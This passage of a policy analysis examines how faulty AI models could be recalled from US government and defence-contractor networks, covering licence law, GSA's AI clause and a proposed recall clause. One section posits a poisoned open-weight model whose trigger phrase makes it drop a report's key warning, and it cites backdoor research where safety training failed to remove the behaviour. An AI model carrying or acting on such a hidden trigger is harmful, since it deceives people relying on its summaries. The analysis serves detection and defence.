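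Refusing to renew a licence is the developer's safest legal option, but also the slowest. If a developer discovers a fault in the third month of a two-year licence, it must wait another 21 months for the licence to expire. Many federal contracts also let the government extend them without the supplier's consent, and a perpetual licence never needs renewal. When a licence expires, the agency loses its permission to run the weights, but the file remains until somebody deletes it.

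Federal law limits the promises an agency can make in a commercial licence. One of GSA's contract clauses in the Code of Federal Regulations is titled "Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations". An official can't agree to cover all of a supplier's future losses, for example, because that could commit money Congress hasn't provided. A promise to stop using a faulty version doesn't have this problem, so an agency could probably agree to one.

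### A claim for money and no injunction

If an agency kept running a model after its licence had clearly ended, it wouldn't risk an injunction (a court order to stop), as a private customer could. Under section 1498(b) of title 28 of the United States Code, a copyright owner's only remedy for infringement by the government is to sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The law also covers contractors who act for the government with its authorization or consent, so a developer couldn't avoid this limit by suing the cloud provider.

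The developer might not have a copyright claim to the weights. Copyright protects works with a human author, and a computer calculates a model's weights automatically during training. A court could find enough human creativity in the engineers' choices to support copyright. If it didn't, the developer would have to rely on its contract and on trade-secret law. Copyright much more clearly covers the serving software.

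### Bitmanagement and the Navy

A German company's suit against the US Navy shows how section 1498(b) works in practice. Bitmanagement made a program for viewing three-dimensional models of places, which the Navy wanted for looking at its bases. The Navy bought 119 copies through a reseller between 2006 and 2012 for $36,480 (*Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States*, appeals judges O'Malley and Newman, 2021).

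Bitmanagement normally controlled its program by requiring each user to contact the company for a licence key that worked on one computer. In 2006 the Navy explained that it couldn't approve such a program for its secure intranet, so Bitmanagement supplied keys that worked on any machine. The company thus gave up its technical control for much the same reason that developers have none over models on classified networks.

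The two sides later agreed on a different safeguard, under which the Navy could install the program widely if it used a tracking tool called Flexera to limit how many people ran it at once. In July 2013 the Navy began copying the program across its network, eventually onto more than 429,000 computers. But Flexera failed to monitor the part of the program that ran inside web browsers.

Bitmanagement sued in July 2016. The trial court ruled for the Navy in 2019, finding that the company's emails had in effect authorized the copying. The appeals court agreed that there was an implied licence, but held that the Navy had infringed the copyright by breaking the licence's terms. Judge Newman thought there was no licence.

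The result depended on whether the tracking requirement was a *covenant* or a *condition*. A covenant is a promise, and a customer who breaks it may owe damages for breach of contract but normally keeps the licence. A condition limits the permission, so a customer who ignores it is copying without a licence. Courts presume that a term is a covenant unless the parties clearly meant otherwise. The court found that the tracking requirement was a condition, because it could see no reason for a company to allow unlimited free copying without tracking.

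The company had won, but it received little. It asked for $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85.9 million. Judge Stark (2025), in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States*, upheld an award of $154,400, plus compensation for delay. The trial court had asked what licence the parties would have negotiated in 2013 if they had bargained over the Navy's actual use:

- 597 licences for individual users at $200 each, or $119,400
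- 100 licences for simultaneous users at $350 each, or $35,000.

The award was less than 0.2% of the claim. According to Stark, a court in such a case measures the owner's loss rather than the government's benefit, because the government has taken "essentially a compulsory, non-exclusive license". Bitmanagement was also in a weak bargaining position because its revenue was falling by about half each year and its potential customers were considering a free alternative.

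A frontier developer would probably get much more. If a court used the $200 million ceiling of Anthropic's two-year agreement as a guide, six months of unlicensed use would cost at most about $50 million. The Pentagon could easily consider that a reasonable price for a model it needed during a war.

A recalled model might be worth much less, however. If the developer had offered a free corrected version, it would have lost little revenue when the agency kept the faulty one. A court that measures only the owner's loss would then award little, no matter how much harm the model did to other people.

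The Navy's records were also incomplete, as it produced usage logs for only two of three years and hadn't tracked some kinds of use at all. A developer that can't monitor use on a classified network would have even less evidence. The case took eight and a half years from Bitmanagement's first complaint to the final ruling, and a faulty model would almost certainly be obsolete after that long.

### The "any lawful use" clause

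On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" provision in "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". The provision takes away most of a developer's power to suspend a model for misuse, because only an illegal use would break the terms. The developer would also have to persuade somebody that the use was illegal, probably while continuing to perform the contract.

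The provision concerns what the Pentagon may do with a model, not how long it may keep one, so a contract could allow every lawful use and still end the licence after a year. But recalling a version during that year would forbid even lawful uses of it. The government could reasonably call that a breach unless the contract made an exception for recalls.

Anthropic's two proposed exceptions wouldn't have helped with a recall, because they restricted particular uses whether or not the model was faulty. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, the exceptions hadn't affected a single government mission. The dispute shows how the Pentagon reacts to limits on use, but it is weaker evidence of how the Pentagon would react to a request that covered only defects.

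### GSA's contract clause

In March, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, GSA proposed a clause for its own AI contracts. The clause would give the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Because the licence would be irrevocable but last only as long as the contract, a developer could decline to renew but couldn't withdraw a faulty version before the contract ended.

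The General Services Administration's draft AI contract terms aimed to prevent suppliers from restricting legitimate federal use by contractual or technical means, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026). Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) reports that the draft also barred suppliers from refusing to answer because of discretionary company policies. A developer that corrected a dangerous model by training it to decline some requests could have broken that rule.

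After strong criticism from industry, GSA (2026) published a second draft in June. This draft limited the government's licence to the work defined in each contract and didn't require developers to disclose their weights (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
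|---|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | Irrevocable during the contract, for any lawful purpose | Limited to the contract's scope | No reported change from June |
| Conflict with the supplier's commercial terms | GSA's clause prevails | GSA's clause prevails | GSA's clause prevails |
| Government's right to suspend the model | If it breaches the rules on unbiased AI | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
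| Supplier's liability for removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, without a cap | Capped | Up to 25% of the affected order |

The final clause therefore probably omits the irrevocable licence. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), which compares the clause with the June draft, does not mention the licence being restored. The wording could still change. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its regulations, which remains policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

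The final clause makes it easier for the government to stop a model but gives developers no matching right. The clause overrides commercial agreements, so a recall right in a developer's ordinary licence could fail if it conflicted with GSA's terms.

However, the clause might help a warning reach the government. Suppliers must report a security incident within 72 hours of discovery if it affects the model and may affect the integrity of government data, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. That data includes the model's answers, so a summary that deceptively omits a warning arguably meets the integrity condition, although a supplier could reply that an accidental fault in training isn't a security incident.

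Ownership of retrained models could also cause conflict. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that, under the March draft, the government would have owned fine-tuned versions built specifically for it, while the developer kept the base model. The final clause similarly separates custom developments from underlying models. If the government's part is a separate adapter, staff can keep it when they delete the base weights. But fine-tuning often produces a single file containing both parts, so the developer couldn't recall its part without destroying the government's.

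GSA's clause wouldn't normally apply to a model that the Pentagon bought under its own contract. For classified military networks, Hegseth's order and the terms of each agreement matter more.

### What a safety-recall clause would need

A workable clause could write the default suspension and commander's override described earlier into the contract, and add what the developer's existing options lack. In plain words, it might read as follows.

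1. The developer may recall a version of its model if it has evidence that the version deceives users or has another serious fault that makes it unsafe for permitted work. An objection to how the government uses a sound model is not a ground for recall.
2. The developer must send a digitally signed notice that identifies the version by its hash, describes the evidence and includes an unclassified test for the fault.
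3. Government staff must suspend the version within 24 hours of verifying the signature. The developer gets no access to the network.
4. A commander may override the suspension for 24 hours. A named senior official may extend the override by up to seven days at a time. Each must state in writing which uses may continue and what precautions staff will take.
5. The developer must supply a corrected version free of charge or refund the unused part of the fee.
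6. Permission to run the recalled version depends on compliance with paragraphs 3 and 4. This condition prevails over the "any lawful use" provision and every other conflicting term.
7. When a replacement is in use, the government must delete the recalled version and certify that it has done so. It may keep one encrypted copy offline for investigations and records.
8. Every cloud provider and integrator that holds a copy must accept the same terms.
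9. The government may not treat an honest recall notice as evidence that the developer is a security risk.

Paragraph 6 applies the lesson of the Bitmanagement case, because a court might otherwise treat the duty to suspend as a mere promise. If the government ignored the clause, the developer could still only claim money. The clause would be useful mainly because it would require a particular official to decide in writing, by a deadline, whether to keep using the model.

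Paragraph 8 is important because the developer's contract may be with an integrator. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) already advises contractors to revise their supplier agreements so that they are told about model changes and security incidents. The same revisions could require contractors to pass on recalls.

### The government's case against recall

The Pentagon's main objection would be that a supplier shouldn't have power over a military operation. In his memorandum, Michael faulted Anthropic for wanting terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". A developer doesn't know what a commander would lose if the model were switched off, and it won't be responsible if the operation fails. The override in paragraph 4 largely answers this objection, although writing a statement takes time that a commander may not have.

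Officials could also fear that a developer would present a political objection as a technical fault. This concern is harder to answer, because the dispute over autonomous weapons showed that the two can be hard to tell apart. Requiring a test that government staff can repeat would expose an invented fault, but it would not settle whether a real fault was serious enough to justify a recall.

A recall system could also attract attackers. A foreign intelligence service that had stolen the developer's signing key could forge a notice that passed the signature check, and even a genuine notice might reveal that the military relied on a faulty model. The government could require a second signature and keep the notices secret, though this would cause some delay.

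Finally, the government can already suspend any model it likes. It could say that it therefore doesn't need the clause, but the clause would require it to use that power.

The Pentagon has a much stronger case against letting developers take weights back without the department's consent than against a duty to suspend a model and then decide what to do with it. Under that duty, the Pentagon's own officials would still make the final decision. After Anthropic's exclusion, a developer might be reluctant to ask for this duty on its own. The government could solve that problem by putting the clause in its standard contract for every supplier.

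## Open-weight models on contractor networks

A developer can recall a model only if it can reach the people who run it. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, so its developer usually doesn't know who those people are.

Suppose a defence contractor downloads an open-weight model from a public website and copies it to its own classified network. The contractor has no account with the developer, so the developer can't cut off access by closing one. Any count of downloads from the website would miss copies, because one download can supply fifty computers and an engineer may pass the file to another company. The developer can publish corrected weights, but nobody has to install them. Taking the faulty model off the website stops new downloads there but has no effect on existing copies.

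The licence seldom helps a developer get a faulty model removed. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users irrevocable permission to run and change them. Meta's Llama licence lets the company demand deletion only if a user has broken its terms, and running a faulty model for a permitted purpose does not break them.

Contractors also change the models they download. They may fine-tune a model on military documents, compress it to run on a smaller computer, and sell it inside a product with another name. Staff who know the model only as their report assistant may then not realize that a warning about "gpt-oss-20b" applies to it.

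### Open models in defence work

Meta's usual terms forbid military use of Llama. In November 2024, the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Scale AI, another contractor, announced a version called Defense Llama the same month. These announcements show that contractors were allowed to use Llama, but not how much military work depends on it.

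OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. By November, the US military and its contractors were showing significant interest in the models, which they saw as a potential basis for secure systems they could customize and run offline. WIRED's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) reported this interest, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. At least one military software company has trained the smaller gpt-oss model further and runs it on users' own devices.

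The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements for classified networks included two suppliers of open models, NVIDIA and the startup Reflection. To Vima's *Top AI Companies Agree to Pentagon Deals for Classified Work* presents these deals as a sign that the department wants to offer open models. NVIDIA's agreement covers its Nemotron models, which can support agents that carry out tasks on their own.

Integrators package open models for customers who don't want to assemble a system themselves. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes how Palantir will build custom Nemotron models for air-gapped government sites. Agencies can train the models on their own data, own the resulting weights, and keep improving them with user feedback. Two agencies that start with the same weights could therefore have different models six months later, neither of which NVIDIA would have seen. Both could still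 have a fault that was in the original. The post is marketing, so it is better evidence of what the product allows than of what agencies do with it.

### What the government knows about contractors' systems

Many contractors do classified work on their own premises and computers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is the authorizing official for about 6,000 of these systems, according to DCSA's *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)*. They range from single computers to networks that link several sites.

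To get a system approved, a contractor writes a security plan and tests its own safeguards. A DCSA specialist reviews the results and, except in rare cases, visits the site. The authorizing official can then approve the system for up to three years. During that time the contractor's security manager decides which changes are relevant to security and need to go to DCSA. Neto explains in *Best Practices for Obtaining & Maintaining an Authorized Information System*, a briefing for contractors, that the contractor must also inspect itself every year and that a senior manager must certify in writing that it has done so. Separate teams, certified by Cyber Command, inspect contractor systems that connect to SIPRNet.

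This process might not record which model runs where. The DCSA (2020) manual includes a software list with columns for each program's maker, name, version and purpose. A contractor could enter gpt-oss-20b there, but it has to list only security-relevant software, and it could reasonably decide that a model for summarizing documents doesn't qualify. It could also list only the program that runs the model and treat the weights as a data file.

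The gaps are probably largest on standalone computers and small isolated networks, where contractors are most likely to want an open model because they can't use one over the internet. The manual exempts these systems from automated inventory checks, though they still need an ordinary inventory. DCSA has since replaced the manual with a guide available through its online register or on request, so the current rules may be stricter.

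The register, eMASS, holds details of each authorized system but can't store classified information, according to DCSA's *NISP eMASS User Account Request Guide*. If a contract classifies the use of a particular model, the record of that use has to stay at the contractor's site. For the other systems, DCSA staff could read the software lists that contractors have submitted. At ten minutes a list, 6,000 lists would take 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 people. That is feasible in an emergency, but it would find only models that contractors had listed under a recognizable name.

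Inspections might not find the rest. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025), which draws on 105 organizations, criticizes oversight of contractors' systems for relying on static checklists, inspections at a single point in time, and paper evidence. Companies also told MITRE that results depended on the DCSA region or the individual inspector. Companies have an interest in lighter inspections, so their complaints warrant some caution, but government assessors also described inconsistency in decisions about whether to accept existing approvals of cloud services.

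### What the government can order

DCSA's strongest power is to withdraw a system's authorization, after which the contractor may no longer process classified information on it. DCSA can approve a standard design once and let a contractor build identical systems at the same facility. If it withdraws approval for the design, all of those systems lose permission to operate.

As with Maven, banning one model would usually be better than closing the whole system, and DCSA can authorize a system on the condition that it not run that model. It is less certain that DCSA would ban a model for distorting summaries, because its standard baseline for contractors' systems assumes that a leak would do moderate harm but that little harm would come from information that is unavailable or altered, as it is in a distorted summary. The government customer can ask for a higher rating, and should if commanders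 will rely on what the model writes.

Contract clauses reach companies that DCSA doesn't inspect. The standard clause for exclusion orders under FASCSA, the 2018 supply-chain law, requires contractors to pass its terms down to their subcontractors, including those that sell commercial products. Each company must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it uses the excluded product. The clause defines this as a search of information the company already has and does not require an audit. A company that never recorded which model is inside its product could search in good faith and still miss an excluded model.

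The March 2026 memorandum against Anthropic covered contractors' work for the Pentagon, whether they had bought Claude directly or received it inside another supplier's tool. In *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), the law firm Taft advised contractors to look for Claude in both their direct purchases and their suppliers' tools, and to check proposals and software they had prepared with it. Taft also expected the Pentagon to ask them to certify that they no longer used Claude.

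A false certificate can lead to heavy penalties, so requiring a certificate gives managers a strong reason to search. But Claude was fairly easy to look for, because a company that used Anthropic's service directly had an account, invoices and network traffic to Anthropic's servers. A copy of gpt-oss on an isolated laptop leaves none of these, and neither does a downloaded copy of a banned DeepSeek model.

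The government already has an alert system for defective parts, the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP). A contractor that finds a counterfeit bolt or a batch of faulty chips can report it to GIDEP, and other members can check whether they bought the same part. The standard contract clause gives contractors 60 days to report counterfeit parts and serious defects in widely used items. GIDEP would be a sensible place for warnings about open-weight models, because its members already use it to look for problems they have in common with competitors.

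It would need some changes first. The clause doesn't normally apply to purchases of commercial products, and it probably doesn't cover a file an engineer downloaded for free. Sixty days is also too long if a model is summarizing intelligence every day. Members identify a bolt by its maker and part number, but a model that someone has fine-tuned and renamed has no equivalent identifier.

A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program, so a buyer can check whether a product contains a library with a known flaw. Many such lists would include the program that loads a model but omit the model's weights. A version for AI can also record the model's name, the hash of its file, the model it was derived from, and the data used to train it. The Pentagon already requires evidence about software components, so adding these four entries would take a contractor little extra work if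 it did so while building the product. It may be impossible to reconstruct them after an engineer has left.

### A hidden trigger in an open model

Suppose an attacker adds text to a widely used open model's training data so that a certain phrase in a report makes the model leave out the report's most important warning. University researchers discover the fault, and the developer publishes a notice, a test and corrected weights.

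A prime contractor, which holds the contract with the government, supplies the port analyst's tool. Nobody outside the company knows that the tool contains the model, so nobody tells the company about the fault. The 2020 DCSA manual makes each contractor's security manager responsible for monitoring all available sources of vulnerability warnings. But the manager may follow lists of software flaws, which may not include a research paper about a model's summaries.

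If the prime contractor does see the notice, it has to ask its suppliers. Suppose it has 20 direct subcontractors, each with 10 suppliers. If every company has a 95% chance of passing the warning to each of its suppliers, then on average one direct subcontractor and about 20 lower-tier suppliers will never hear of it. The prime contractor may not know those 20 suppliers exist. It would reach more of them by publishing the warning where they can all see it than by relying on each company to forward it.

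The companies that hear the warning then have to check their models. How they can do this depends on what they did to the original file.

| What the company has | How to recognize it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The original file | Compare its hash with the published one | Someone overlooks a copy or a backup |
| A compressed copy | Check conversion records, or compress the original in the same way and compare | Nobody recorded the method |
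| A fine-tuned copy with a new name | Compare its weights with the original's, number by number | The company no longer has the original |
| A smaller model trained on the original's summaries | Check training records and run the test | There are no records, and the fault appears only rarely |

The third check works because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights don't match even if they have the same size and design. A close match is therefore strong evidence that one model came from the other, whatever its name. The check fails for the smaller model because it contains none of the original's weights.

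A company should not assume that fine-tuning has removed the trigger. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Fine-tuning might also weaken a trigger without removing it. If a renamed copy still omits the warning in 5% of reports containing the phrase, a test with 20 reports containing the phrase has a 64% chance of revealing the fault. With 90, the chance is 99%.

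A company that finds the model can switch it off the same day. According to Neto's briefing, contractors should fix technical vulnerabilities within 15 days and administrative problems, such as outdated paperwork, within 30. A security manager who regards a fault in the model as a quality problem might apply neither deadline.

Proving that a model has been removed takes longer. Each subcontractor could list the hashes of all the files on its systems, run the test on every remaining model, and sign a certificate for the company above it. The prime contractor would then certify removal across the whole chain to the Pentagon, relying mostly on records it can't inspect. If a company retires a whole system, a DCSA specialist checks that the company has wiped the drives, but the 2020 manual lets the specialist wait until the next review or other contact.

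Dormant computers are easy to miss. Under the same manual, a contractor with permission to leave a system dormant can do so for up to 180 days without further approval. A laptop put in a safe the day before the warning could return to use almost six months later with the faulty model still on it, after the prime contractor had certified that every copy was gone. The manual requires staff to install updates as soon as such a system returns to service, but this would help only if someone had put the model on the list of things to update.

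### What local control makes easier

The contractor in this example never needed the developer's permission to stop, test or repair its model. If its engineers have enough chips and skill, they can retrain the model inside the classified network, so no new weights have to cross the air gap. They can also test the model with secret documents that they couldn't send to a developer.

A supplier cannot take an open-weight model away from a contractor during a crisis. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a contractor with its own copy of an open model could have kept working. The lack of a recall path protects contractors from an unreliable supplier, but it is dangerous when the model itself is unreliable, because the supplier cannot withdraw it.

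Open weights can also make faults easier to find, because outside researchers can run as many tests as they like on the same file that a contractor uses. They can't do this with Claude Gov. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has claimed that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source", TechSpot reports, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. Nobody can find a hidden trigger by reading the weights alone, and an attacker can also study the file and may find a phrase that exploits a fault before researchers do.

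These advantages depend heavily on who has the model. A large contractor may have engineers who can retrain it and staff who follow AI research, while a small subcontractor may have only the person who downloaded it and a security manager who has never heard of it. MITRE found that small companies already struggle to understand the Pentagon's security requirements.

Small companies would probably do better to get open models through an integrator that keeps a list of its customers, tests new versions and is required by contract to warn customers about faults. The integrator could then send a recall notice to everyone on the list. It still couldn't switch the model off without customers' consent, because they would have their own copies under an irrevocable licence.
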